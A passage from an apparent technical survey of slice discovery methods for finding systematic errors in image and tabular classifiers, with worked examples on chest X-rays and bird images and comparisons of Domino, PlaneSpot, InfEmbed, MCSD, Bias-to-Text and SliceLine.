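A missed pneumothorax and a false alarm can have the same loss, so Spotlight may put them in one region. Domino models the true label and the prediction separately. It assumes that each image belongs to one of *k* clusters, and that each cluster has its own bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, its own proportions of true labels and its own proportions of predictions. Let *yᵢ* be the true label of image *i*, *ŷᵢ* the model's prediction and *Sᵢ* the cluster. Domino looks for the clusters that maximise

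$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_i=j)\;P(z_i\mid S_i=j)\;P(y_i\mid S_i=j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i\mid S_i=j)^{\gamma}.$$

The first factor is the cluster's share of the data, and the second is the density of its cloud at the image's position. The third is the share of the cluster's images that have this true label, and the fourth is the share that have this prediction. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to position. At γ = 0, the formula describes an ordinary Gaussian mixture.

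Suppose the detector misses a collapsed lung in an X-ray, and that it does well on one cluster, A, and badly on another, B. For simplicity, let the embedding have one dimension. Cluster A is centred at 0 and cluster B at 3, both have a spread of 1, and the X-ray lies at 1.

| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Density at the X-ray's position | 0.242 | 0.054 |
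| Share labelled "pneumothorax" | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Share predicted "no pneumothorax" | 0.2 | 0.6 |

At γ = 1, the four numbers for A multiply to 0.0310 and those for B to 0.0058. The X-ray's membership in B is therefore 0.0058 / (0.0310 + 0.0058), or about 16%. Other values of γ change the result:

| γ | Membership in A | Membership in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 32% | 68% |
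| 10 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Based on its position alone, the X-ray belongs with the patients the model detects. Raising γ by 1 multiplies the odds of B by (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.2), or about 3.4, and the X-ray moves to B when γ reaches about 2.4.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ at 10, which looks extreme in this example but is less so in a real embedding. Domino compresses long embeddings to 128 dimensions, then multiplies the densities along all of them. If A were just 10% denser than B along each axis, it would be about 200,000 times denser overall. With γ = 10, the labels and predictions in the example favour B by a factor of about 190,000, which would roughly cancel A's advantage. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ if the members of a slice seem to have nothing in common, and to raise it if the model does well on the slices.

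When Eyuboglu and colleagues started the fitting from k-means clusters, the resulting slices mixed errors with correct predictions. They therefore start each cluster with images from one cell of the *confusion matrix*, the table that crosses true labels with predictions. Domino fits 25 clusters and ranks them by the difference between their proportions of true and predicted labels. In the example, 90% of the X-rays in B show a pneumothorax but the model predicts one in only 40%, so B ranks above A, where both figures are 80%. This ranking would overlook a cluster with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, because its proportions would match. Domino then searches for phrases that describe the top clusters.

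### Domino's benchmark

Testing a slice discovery method requires models with known failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues created them from datasets that already had detailed labels, using the three origins of error slices that they had found in the literature:

- For a rare slice, they reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class in the training data.
- For a correlation slice, they selected the data so that an attribute correlated with the label at between 0.2 and 0.8.
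- For a noisy-label slice, they gave between 1% and 30% of a subclass wrong labels.

They trained a network on each dataset and kept the case only if the slice met their 10-point threshold for an error slice. This produced 1,235 *settings*, each with a dataset, a trained model and a hidden list of the images in the slice.

| | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
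| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG (brain-wave) recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

The main measure is *precision-at-10*. A method ranks the inputs in each cluster by how strongly they belong to it, and precision-at-10 is the share of the top ten that come from the true slice. If eight of the top ten X-rays lack a drain, the score for the no-drain slice is 0.8. If a method returns several clusters, its score for a slice is the highest score among them.

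Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Every setting contained a failure to find, so Domino missed nearly two thirds of them. The 36% figure may understate its performance, since a trained network can also fail on groups that the benchmark does not list. To reduce this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated models whose other errors were random, and scores were often higher on those.

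The labels are not fully reliable. Yu and colleagues examined the 886 publicly available settings and found that the model did better than average on some of the listed error slices. In their own tests, they used only the worst slice in each setting.

A perfect precision-at-10 can also be misleading, because it doesn't measure how much of the slice a cluster covers. Plumb and colleagues give an example from Domino's published results. The true slice was people wearing glasses, but the images Domino returned showed men wearing glasses. These images all belong to the slice, so the score is high, but a developer might conclude that the model treats men and women differently.

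### When the confusion matrix did better

Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared clustering methods on the same embeddings. On photographs with rare or noisy-label slices, Domino's mixture model averaged a precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice the score of GEORGE, the next best method. On correlation slices, however, a much simpler baseline scored higher. It does not use the embedding and groups inputs by confusion-matrix cell, so all misses form one group and all false alarms another.

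This happens because a detector that relies on drains misses mainly patients without them, so most of its misses fall in the correlation slice. In the constructed example of 1,000 collapsed lungs, 90 of the 130 misses lacked a drain, so ten misses picked at random would score 0.69 on average. A stronger correlation would bring the score closer to 1.

A developer looking at the 130 misses still has to notice that most of them lack a drain. But more than half of the benchmark's settings are correlation slices, and for these a developer can look through the misses and false alarms before trying anything more complicated.

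### PlaneSpot

PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, also adds a coordinate for errors, but first shrinks the embedding so that this coordinate can influence the clusters. For all images of one class, it reduces the model's own activations to two dimensions with scvis, a technique developed for sorting biological cells into types. It then adds a third coordinate, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a user-set weight. Finally, it fits a Gaussian mixture and chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters.

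It ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 40 errors scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, while a cluster of ten images that are all misclassified scores 1 × 10 = 10. This favours failures that affect many images over those that affect a few odd images.

To test the method, Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a generator of simple pictures containing squares, circles, rectangles and text. They trained networks to detect squares but deliberately mislabelled certain combinations, such as pictures with a small orange square on a grey background. The networks learned to fail on exactly those combinations, so the researchers knew every failure. For each failure, they took the clusters in which at least 80% of the images came from it, and counted the failure as discovered if those clusters together contained at least 80% of its images. This is stricter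 than precision-at-10 because the clusters must cover most of the failure. They then repeated the test on photographs with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

| Share of failures discovered | Simple pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |

Even with the easier thresholds, every method did much worse on photographs. The failures came from systematic mislabelling, and Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that naturally occurring failures may differ.

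### InfEmbed

InfEmbed groups errors by the training data behind them. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, want the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", and they define the reason with influence functions. The influence of a training image on a test image is an estimate of how the loss on the test image would change if one removed the training image and retrained the model. For a training image *a* and a test image *b*, it is

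$$I(a,b)=\nabla_\theta L(a)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(b),$$

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters θ, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Two test images have similar explanations if the same training images influence them in the same way.

If a detector is trained on 100,000 X-rays, each test image has a list of 100,000 influences, one per training image, which is too long to cluster conveniently. Wang and colleagues compress this list into a short vector, the *influence embedding*. The dot product of a training image's vector and a test image's vector approximates the influence of the training image on the test image. InfEmbed then applies k-means to the vectors of the test images.

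K-means works better here because the vectors already contain information about errors. In the simplest case, which uses only the gradients of the last layer and leaves out *H*, the similarity of two images is

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;\times\;z^{\top}z'.$$

Here *y* is the true label written as ones and zeros, *p* contains the predicted probabilities, and *z* is the last-layer embedding. The first factor compares the images' errors, and the second is high when the model represents the images similarly.

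Suppose the detector gives a collapsed lung a 10% probability of pneumothorax. The difference *y* − *p* is then (0.9, −0.9). The first factor takes these values when we compare this miss with other X-rays:

| Compared with | *y′* − *p′* | First factor |
|---|---|---|
| Another collapsed lung, given 10% | (0.9, −0.9) | 1.62 |
| A collapsed lung, given 90% | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.18 |
| A healthy lung, given 90% | (−0.9, 0.9) | −1.62 |

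InfEmbed tends to group misses with other misses and separate them from false alarms, whereas Domino does so only with a suitable γ. Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed outperformed earlier methods on Domino's benchmark and on SpotCheck.

The method needs the model's parameters and training data, whereas Domino needs only the model's predictions, so it can examine a model that a company offers over the internet. The method also defines coherence differently from usual, treating errors as coherent if they come from the same training images, even if they share nothing that a person could name.

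### Manifold compactness

Most of these methods assume that nearby images have something in common. Yu and colleagues instead measure coherence directly and make it part of the search. Variance, the spread of a slice around its centre, can be a misleading measure of coherence. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blond men are a more specific group than blond people, yet their embeddings had a higher variance (39.6, compared with 36.2 for blond people as a whole).

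Yu and colleagues suspect that the trouble lies in straight-line distance. Embeddings tend to lie on a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Two points on opposite sides of a fold can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. To follow the surface, Yu and colleagues connect each image to its ten nearest neighbours. They set *qᵢⱼ* to 1 if image *j* is among the ten nearest neighbours of image *i* and to 0 otherwise, and define the *manifold compactness* of a slice *S* as

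$$\mathrm{MC}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij}.$$

Compactness is the average number of a slice member's ten nearest neighbours that also belong to the slice. It can be compared fairly only between slices of the same size, because larger slices contain more neighbours by chance. Compactness rose whenever Yu and colleagues moved from a broader to a more specific group in CelebA.

Their method, MCSD, gives each image a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 and maximises

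$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_i w_j q_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n.$$

The first sum rewards high loss and the second rewards compactness. The user sets λ, which balances the two, and α, the maximum share of the *n* images.

Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on a model that detects blond hair and correctly classifies 76.4% of blond people. The slice MCSD found had an accuracy of 33.8% and a compactness of 8.09, and a random sample from it showed only men. Spotlight's slice had a lower accuracy, 26.3%, but also a lower compactness, 5.71. On chest X-rays of healthy patients, where the model was right 91.0% of the time, MCSD found a slice with an accuracy of 63.3%, and all the X-rays sampled from it were side views.

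These compactness scores favour MCSD, since it optimises for them. Precision-at-10 on the 886 public settings of Domino's benchmark is a more independent test:

| Precision-at-10 | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot ranks last in this benchmark, although it ranked first in its own developers' tests. The tests use different data and different criteria for success. Yu and colleagues also describe using CLIP embeddings for the methods they compared, whereas PlaneSpot normally uses the model's own activations. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the methods will compare on another model.

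### The choice of embedding

GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot normally use the activations of the model under investigation, while Domino uses an outside network. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by running Domino's clustering on several embeddings. On photographs, the trained models' own activations scored nearly 15 points lower in precision-at-10 than either CLIP or BiT, a network trained on images without text. CLIP and BiT did equally well, so training on text does not explain their advantage.

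A more likely explanation is that a classifier keeps the information that helps it predict its labels and can lose the rest. If a network learning to recognise marine mammals sees very few dolphins, it may never develop features that distinguish them from other animals. Its embedding then scatters the dolphins, and no clustering algorithm can group them. CLIP and BiT learned from much broader data and are more likely to have such features.

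The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, because there the model uses the hidden attribute to make its predictions. A detector that relies on drains has to represent drains somewhere in its activations. A model's reliance on one attribute can also hide others. d'Eon and colleagues describe a bird classifier that recognises land and water in the background instead of the birds. Its activations would mostly represent backgrounds, so Spotlight could do little to separate the types of bird.

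Outside embeddings also worked better in some experiments with GEORGE. On CelebA, *No Subclass Left Behind* reports that clusters of BiT embeddings were nearly as useful for retraining as the true group labels, and much more useful than clusters of the model's own activations.

However, an outside network has to suit the data. In tests by Plumb and colleagues, Spotlight beat Domino on simple pictures of shapes but lost to it on photographs. Through further experiments, they traced part of this reversal to CLIP, which probably saw many photographs and few such pictures in training. Ordinary CLIP is also likely to represent X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. With simulated models, the better of these scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. With trained models, the detectors' own activations again did worst on rare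 and noisy-label slices but performed comparably on correlation slices.

A developer who suspects that a model has learned a shortcut can start by clustering its errors using the model's own activations. If the developer suspects a rare subgroup instead, an embedding from a different model is the better choice, provided that model was trained on similar images.

### How many clusters, and how large

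Every method needs some setting that determines the number or size of its slices:

| Method | What determines the number or size of slices |
|---|---|
| GEORGE | Silhouette score |
| Spotlight | Minimum size *S* |
| Domino | A fixed number of clusters (25) |
| PlaneSpot | Bayesian information criterion |
| InfEmbed | A number of clusters chosen by the user |
| MCSD | Maximum share α of the data |

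Using too few clusters merges separate failures, while using too many splits a single failure. Plumb and colleagues attributed a significant portion of the failures that all the methods they tested missed to merging, and discovery rates fell as a model's number of failures rose from one to three. Splitting does less harm if a person sees all the pieces, because they can combine groups such as "zebras with people" and "zebras without people". In one real dataset, a model failed on images of ties without people, but the images of cats wearing ties lay apart from the rest.

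The size of a slice matters as much as the number of slices. When Yu and colleagues limited MCSD's slice of blond people to 0.5% of the data, its compactness was only 1.00. At 5%, the compactness was 8.09 and the accuracy was 33.8%. At 30%, the accuracy rose to 67.7%, not far below the 76.4% for all blond people.

One setting may not suit every failure in a model. Plumb and colleagues tried two values of Spotlight's minimum size that worked almost equally well on average, but the results differed considerably between broad and narrow failures. They could tune the methods because they knew the true failures, but a developer with a real model doesn't know them. Wang and colleagues offer a more practical variant, InfEmbed-Rule, in which the user specifies what counts as a problem, such as more than 50 images with an accuracy below 60%. The method then keeps dividing clusters until it finds one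 that meets this definition or the clusters become too small.

### Distances in high dimensions

Clustering becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows, partly because many small, irrelevant differences add up and can outweigh the few that matter. Plumb and colleagues ran PlaneSpot on simple pictures with embeddings of different sizes. It found 85% of failures with two dimensions, 86% with four, 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen.

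The method of reducing the dimensions also affects the discovery rate. With two dimensions, principal component analysis led to a discovery rate of 70% on the simple pictures and 33% on photographs. Techniques that try to preserve neighbourhoods, such as scvis and t-SNE, reached about 85% and 48%. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so it can discard an attribute that matters for errors but contributes little to the overall variation.

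### Slices that the embedding does not separate

If an embedding does not represent an attribute, images with and without that attribute are mixed together, and no clustering setting will separate them. In Plumb and colleagues' tests, every method was less likely to find failures that depended on whether the square was in the upper half of the image. d'Eon and colleagues warn that Spotlight can reveal systematic errors but cannot prove that a model has none, since a biased embedding may hide them.

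A clustering algorithm can also miss failures that are visible in the embedding. In two-dimensional maps of several large datasets, Plumb and colleagues found failures that earlier researchers had documented. Many appeared as small clumps or odd shapes, which a standard clustering algorithm is unlikely to return as a group. They propose showing the map to a person, who can draw a boundary around a group by hand and adjust it after looking at the images inside.

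## Putting a discovered cluster into words

A cluster is only a list of images, so a person who groups X-rays the model got wrong still has to work out what those images have in common. Looking through them is slow, and two people can give the same cluster different names. Several methods therefore use vision-language models to suggest a description.

### Matching phrases to a cluster

Domino picks its description from a list of candidate phrases, which can come from any source because no phrase has to belong to a particular image. It works in four steps:

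1. Compute a vector for every phrase with the text half of a model such as CLIP.
2. Average the vectors of the cluster's images, giving more weight to images that belong to it more strongly.
3. Subtract the average vector of all images in the cluster's most common class.
4. Return the phrase whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

If *tⱼ* is the vector of phrase *j*, the description is

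$$\arg\max_j\; t_j^{\top}\left(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\right).$$

Suppose a classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds and often misclassifies waterbirds in forests. For simplicity, let the embedding have two dimensions, one for how clearly a picture shows a waterbird and one for how much forest it shows. The cluster's average is (0.90, 0.20) and the average of all waterbirds is (0.90, 0.05), so the difference is (0, 0.15).

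| Phrase | Vector | Score with the cluster's average | Score after subtracting the class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a waterbird" | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| "a waterbird in a forest" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| "a forest" | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The subtraction changes the top-ranked phrase from "a waterbird" to "a forest". The developer learns nothing from "a waterbird", because it is true of every image in the class.

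The class average includes the cluster's own images, but this doesn't change the winner. If the cluster lies entirely within the class and makes up a share *p* of it, then

$$\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}=(1-p)\left(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{rest}}\right),$$

where "rest" means the other images in the class. The phrases therefore rank in the same order as if Domino had compared the cluster with those other images. The comparison ignores which of them the model classified correctly. The winning phrase describes what sets the cluster apart from the rest of its class, which may not be what causes the errors.

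### How often Domino finds the right name

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured this on the photographs in their benchmark, where they knew the name of every slice. They counted a description as right if it was the slice's name or a synonym of it in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.

| Position of the true name | Rare slices | Correlation slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
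| First | 34.7% | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| In the top ten | 57.4% | 55.4% | 48.7% |

The list contained thousands of phrases, so these rates are far above chance. But a developer who reads only the top phrase will usually not find the true name, and one who reads the top ten will still miss it in roughly half the cases. Some of these misses may be less serious, since a different phrase can also describe a slice well. However, these slices already had names in their datasets, and a failure that takes a whole sentence to describe would probably be harder to find in a list.

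### A direction in place of an average

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use the model's errors to choose a description. For each class, they train a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to predict from an image's CLIP vector whether the original model got the image right. A flat boundary separates the images predicted right from those predicted wrong, and the direction perpendicular to it points from easy images towards hard ones. If the classifier predicts errors well on images it has not seen, the original model's errors in that class follow a consistent pattern.

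To describe the direction, they start from a reference caption *r* that fits the whole class, such as "a photo of a cat", and a list of more specific captions *c*. Each caption's score is the dot product of the failure direction with

$$\hat c=\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}.$$

The subtraction isolates what the specific caption adds to the general one. In the waterbird example, suppose *r* is "a waterbird" and the failure direction is (0, 1). "A waterbird in a forest" then scores 0.95 and "a forest" scores 0.71, so the more complete description ranks higher. Jain and colleagues argue that their approach is more direct than Domino's, which describes the average of a selected group instead of the pattern of errors.

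They tested the captions on CIFAR-100, after making one subclass of each broad class rare in the training data. The caption naming the rare subclass ranked first in 80% of the broad classes and in the top two in 95%. Each list of captions contained only the names of the five subclasses, so random guessing would have scored 20% and 40%, and these figures are not comparable with Domino's.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no labelled failures, the method described the hard cats as white cats on grass. Jain and colleagues checked such captions by finding the test images closest to each one in CLIP's space. The model did worse on the images closest to the "hard" captions than on those closest to the "easy" ones. They also gave an image generator a mixture of the reference caption and the failure direction, which requires no caption list, and it too produced white cats on grass.

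The direction can be useful even if a person has to describe it. Among chest X-rays labelled as free of effusion (fluid around the lungs), those the method marked as hardest looked blurry and dark, so the researchers checked how the X-rays had been taken. Hospitals use front-to-back X-rays, which are usually less clear, for patients too ill to stand. These X-rays made up 38% of the class but 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images the method flagged.

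If a model fails on waterbirds in forests and also on waterbirds at night, a single direction per class cannot separate the two failures. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies only the most prominent failure.

### Contrasting hard clusters with easy ones

Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, look for sentences that fit a cluster of hard images but not the most similar cluster of easy ones. They split the images by the model's confidence, so the method needs no true labels. They then cluster the hard and easy images separately and pair each hard cluster with its nearest easy cluster. They compared four ways of choosing three sentences for each hard cluster:

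- **TopS** takes the sentences closest to the hard cluster, with no contrast.
- **SetDiff** does the same but first removes sentences that also fit the easy cluster.
- **PDiff** takes the sentences whose similarity to the hard cluster most exceeds their similarity to the easy one. This is close to Domino's formula, with the easy cluster in place of the class average.
- **FPDiff** applies PDiff only to sentences that fit the hard cluster well.

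Csurka and colleagues counted a sentence as a true failure description if the model's average performance on images that fit the sentence was more than a fifth of a standard deviation below its overall average. The *hardness ratio* is the share of a cluster's chosen sentences that pass this test. The *coverage ratio* is the share of the cluster's images that a chosen sentence fits, averaged over the chosen sentences. If a cluster has 40 images, its three chosen sentences fit 40, 30 and 20 of them, and one sentence passes the test, the coverage ratio is 75% and the hardness ratio is 33%.

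One of their experiments used a model that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, person, vehicle and so on. It had learned from European cities in clear daylight. They tested it on three collections: ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night), IDD (roads in and around Indian cities) and WD2 (a mix of difficult conditions). The sentence list had 148 entries. Each cell gives coverage, then hardness:

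| Method | ACDC | IDD | WD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopS | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.72 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.40 |
| SetDiff | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.62 |
| PDiff | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.22 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| FPDiff | 0.57 / 0.24 | 0.50 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.71 |

The IDD column shows that a description can be accurate but useless. TopS returned sentences such as "an image with people on the road", which fitted most of the images but had almost nothing to do with the errors. Contrast helped on both IDD and WD2.

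On ACDC, TopS returned the sentence "taken at night", a real cause of failure, but the contrasting methods dropped it because the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes. The contrasting methods recovered the sentence when Csurka and colleagues split the images by the model's measured accuracy instead of its confidence, apparently because the model had been confident about some night scenes that it labelled badly. Developers who have true labels should therefore use them for the split, although in this experiment the methods then missed other causes, such as motion blur.

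The contrasting methods also often returned "foggy" and "rainy" on ACDC. Both words described the clusters accurately, but the model's performance in fog and rain was not quite poor enough to meet the threshold for a failure.

Csurka and colleagues got poor results on ImageNet, where they analysed each class separately. They report hardness ratios between 0.13 and 0.24 for all three classifiers, so at least three quarters of the sentences did not describe a failure. Mistakes between similar classes were particularly hard to describe. If a model confuses acoustic guitars with electric guitars and banjos, sentences about those instruments also rank highly for the correctly classified guitars, so the contrast removes them.

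### Captions in place of a fixed list

All these methods depend on the list of candidate phrases. If the list has no phrase about chest drains, the best match for a cluster of untreated patients will be a phrase about something else, and the developer cannot tell from the ranking that the right phrase is missing.

A longer list only partly solves the problem. Csurka and colleagues tried three lists on WD2. One, derived from the dataset's own labels, consisted mostly of object names and was not detailed enough to describe the hard clusters. Another, with 1,016 sentences written by a language model, contained many near-duplicates, such as "enigmatic night" and "miraculous midnight". The methods could return only three sentences per cluster, too few to include all the near-duplicates, so their measured coverage of the known failures fell.

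Bias-to-Text takes its vocabulary from the images. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, run a captioning model on all the images of a class that the classifier got wrong, and extract the most prominent keywords from the captions. Many of these, such as "bird", fit the correctly classified images just as well. To filter them out, the method scores each keyword *a* by its average CLIP similarity to the wrong images minus its average similarity to the correct ones:

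$$s(a)=\operatorname{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\operatorname{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}}).$$

On a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, "bamboo" scored highly for the waterbird class, while "species" scored close to zero. "Bamboo" is more specific than the dataset's own label, which was only "land". The method also returned "man" for blond people whom a hair-colour classifier had missed, and "flower" for ImageNet ants that a classifier had labelled as bees.

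Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a waterbird keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match it. This is weaker support than it appears, because both figures depend on how CLIP similarities differ between the same correct and incorrect images. They would tend to be correlated even if CLIP matched the keyword to the wrong images.

More recent methods pass the captions to a language model. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that locate objects in images. A vision-language model describes regions of a sample of images, and a language model turns recurring attributes in the descriptions into hypotheses, such as "the object is partly hidden by a car". The language model also suggests hypotheses from general knowledge, such as "bicycle at night". The method therefore describes each slice before forming it. For each region, the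 vision-language model answers whether the hypothesis holds, and its relative preference for "yes" over "no" gives a score between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues keep a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

They measure this trend in a window that slides over the regions in order of score, and use the steepest slope they find. This can detect a failure that occurs only when the attribute is very pronounced, but taking the maximum over many small windows also makes chance patterns more likely to pass.

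The method reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73 on its creators' own benchmark of detection failures, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. Precision-at-10 does not measure whether the words are right, so this result is not evidence of an improvement on Domino's 35% to 41%. The benchmark is also cleaner than real data, because the creators replaced the model's errors with correct predictions unless the errors belonged to a slice they had defined.

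### When the describing model is wrong

Captions avoid the fixed list but introduce the captioning model's own mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' tests on household objects from around the world, the keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave". The wardrobes came from low-income countries and often stood in dark rooms. For photographs with artificial frost, the keyword was "window", apparently because the frost looked like a frosted pane. A person can work out the real attribute from these words only by looking at the images.

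Other mistakes are more harmful. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that models trained on images and text from the web may carry social biases into the descriptions. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that classified CelebA faces by sex. Its method, which is based on concept bottleneck models, found a slice of misclassified female faces. For that slice, the description step of Bias-to-Text returned "native" and that of Domino returned "man".

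Konforti and colleagues, who developed a competing method, present this as evidence that outside models can bring their own biases into an explanation. Their single example does not show how common such descriptions are. Bias-to-Text's CLIP score is not a reliable safeguard against them, since "native" was among the highest-scoring keywords.

The description "man" may have a simpler cause than social bias. The phrase list contained a male and a female version of each attribute, and Domino subtracts the average of the cluster's class, in this case women, from the cluster's average. Suppose CLIP's space had an axis running from −1 for "man" to 1 for "woman", with the average for women's faces at 0.9 and the misclassified faces at 0.7. The difference is −0.2, so "man" scores 0.2 and "woman" scores −0.2, although every face in the cluster lies much closer to "woman". A filter like the one in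 FPDiff would reject "man" because its similarity to the cluster itself is −0.7.

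## Inferring attributes first, then searching for high-error combinations

Several methods first describe every input by a list of attributes, then search for attributes, or combinations of attributes, with a high error rate. This avoids having to name a cluster afterwards, because the attributes that define each group also describe it. For example, the group "no drain, taken at night" contains exactly the X-rays that carry both labels, though the labels may be wrong.

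### Searching the columns of a table

Tables are the easiest case because the attributes are already recorded. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, in which a slice is a set of conditions joined by "and", such as "country = Germany and sex = male". Slice Finder first converts numerical columns into ranges, such as ages 20 to 30. Chung and colleagues prefer such slices to clusters because the members of a cluster can still differ in most columns.

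For each candidate, Slice Finder compares the model's loss inside the slice with its loss on the rest of the data. A statistical test (Welch's t-test) checks whether the difference could be due to chance, and the *effect size* measures how large it is:

$$\phi=\sqrt{2}\;\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{in}}+\sigma^2_{\text{out}}}},$$

where μ is the average loss and σ² its variance. An effect size of 1 means that the two averages lie one standard deviation apart. In the constructed example of 1,000 collapsed lungs, let a miss count as a loss of 1 and a detection as 0. The averages are 0.45 without a drain and 0.05 with one, the variances are 0.2475 and 0.0475, and the effect size is 1.04. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.8 is large and 1.3 very large.

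Slices can rank differently by effect size than by loss. Chung and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its loss was higher for people in professional occupations (0.45) than for men (0.41), but the effect size was smaller (0.18, compared with 0.28). The effect size was larger for men because the rest of the data consisted of women, for whom the loss was only 0.22.

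Slice Finder starts with single conditions and adds more step by step. It ranks slices with fewer conditions first. Once a slice passes both tests, Slice Finder does not report narrower versions of that slice, so the developer does not have to read many variants of "no drain". But Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) object in *SliceLine* that this rule can hide the slices with the largest errors. For example, if "no drain" passes with a miss rate of 45%, Slice Finder does not report "no drain and a small pneumothorax", even if that slice has a miss rate of 80%.

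SliceLine, their alternative, gives every slice *S* a score and returns the highest:

$$\text{score}(S)=\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right).$$

The first part rewards a high average error in the slice relative to the average over all *n* inputs, and the second penalises small slices. The no-drain slice has 3.46 times the average error and makes up a fifth of the data, so at α = 0.95 it scores 0.95 × 2.46 − 0.05 × 4 = 2.14. Only slices that score above zero count as problems, so the choice of α matters. At α = 0.5, a slice could score above zero only if it contained more errors than the whole dataset, which is impossible. The no-drain slice scores above zero only when α exceeds 0.62.

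### The number of combinations

Suppose each image has 40 yes-or-no attributes, and a slice can fix one, two or three of them to either value:

| Attributes fixed | Ways to choose them | Patterns of yes and no | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 2 | 780 | 4 | 3,120 |
| 3 | 9,880 | 8 | 79,040 |
| Total | | | 82,240 |

A computer can check 82,240 combinations quickly, but testing so many makes false discoveries likely. Allowing a fourth attribute adds another 1.46 million combinations, and with no limit on the number of attributes per combination, there are about 10¹⁹.

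Sagadeeva and Boehm's SliceLine avoids checking most combinations because adding a condition to a slice can only remove members, so neither its size nor its total error can grow. By default, SliceLine ignores slices with fewer than 32 members or less than 1% of the data, whichever is larger. If only 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a pacemaker, it can therefore skip all 3,042 longer combinations that include "pacemaker". It also calculates an upper limit on the score of each slice's narrower versions, and skips them if that limit is too low for any of them to be among the highest-scoring slices. The search therefore still returns the slices with the highest scores.

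*AutoSlicer* (2022) also uses a minimum slice size, and reports that raising it greatly reduces the number of candidate slices. Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm note that repeating the whole search whenever the data or model changes is wasteful, and they adapt SliceLine to handle such updates.

A decision tree can replace the full search and takes less computation. Smith, Holder and colleagues (2023) applied one to a model that predicts sepsis in *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using conformal trees*, using patient records from a hospital in Atlanta. The tree splits the patients at the column and value that best separate large prediction errors from small ones, then splits each part again in the same way. One resulting group might be "women aged 35 to 50".

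Because such a tree splits on one column at a time, it can miss a failure that depends on two. Suppose a model fails on young men and old women but not on old men or young women, and the four groups are equally large. Neither age nor sex alone separates the errors, so neither gives the tree a useful first split. A search over pairs of attributes would find both failing groups.

### Specification sheets

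For images, someone has to supply the attributes. In 2014, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh, in *Towards Transparent Systems*, proposed giving a vision model a "specification sheet" that lists the conditions under which it is likely to fail. They began with images labelled by yes-or-no attributes, such as "blonde hair", and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model and collect the images it gets wrong.
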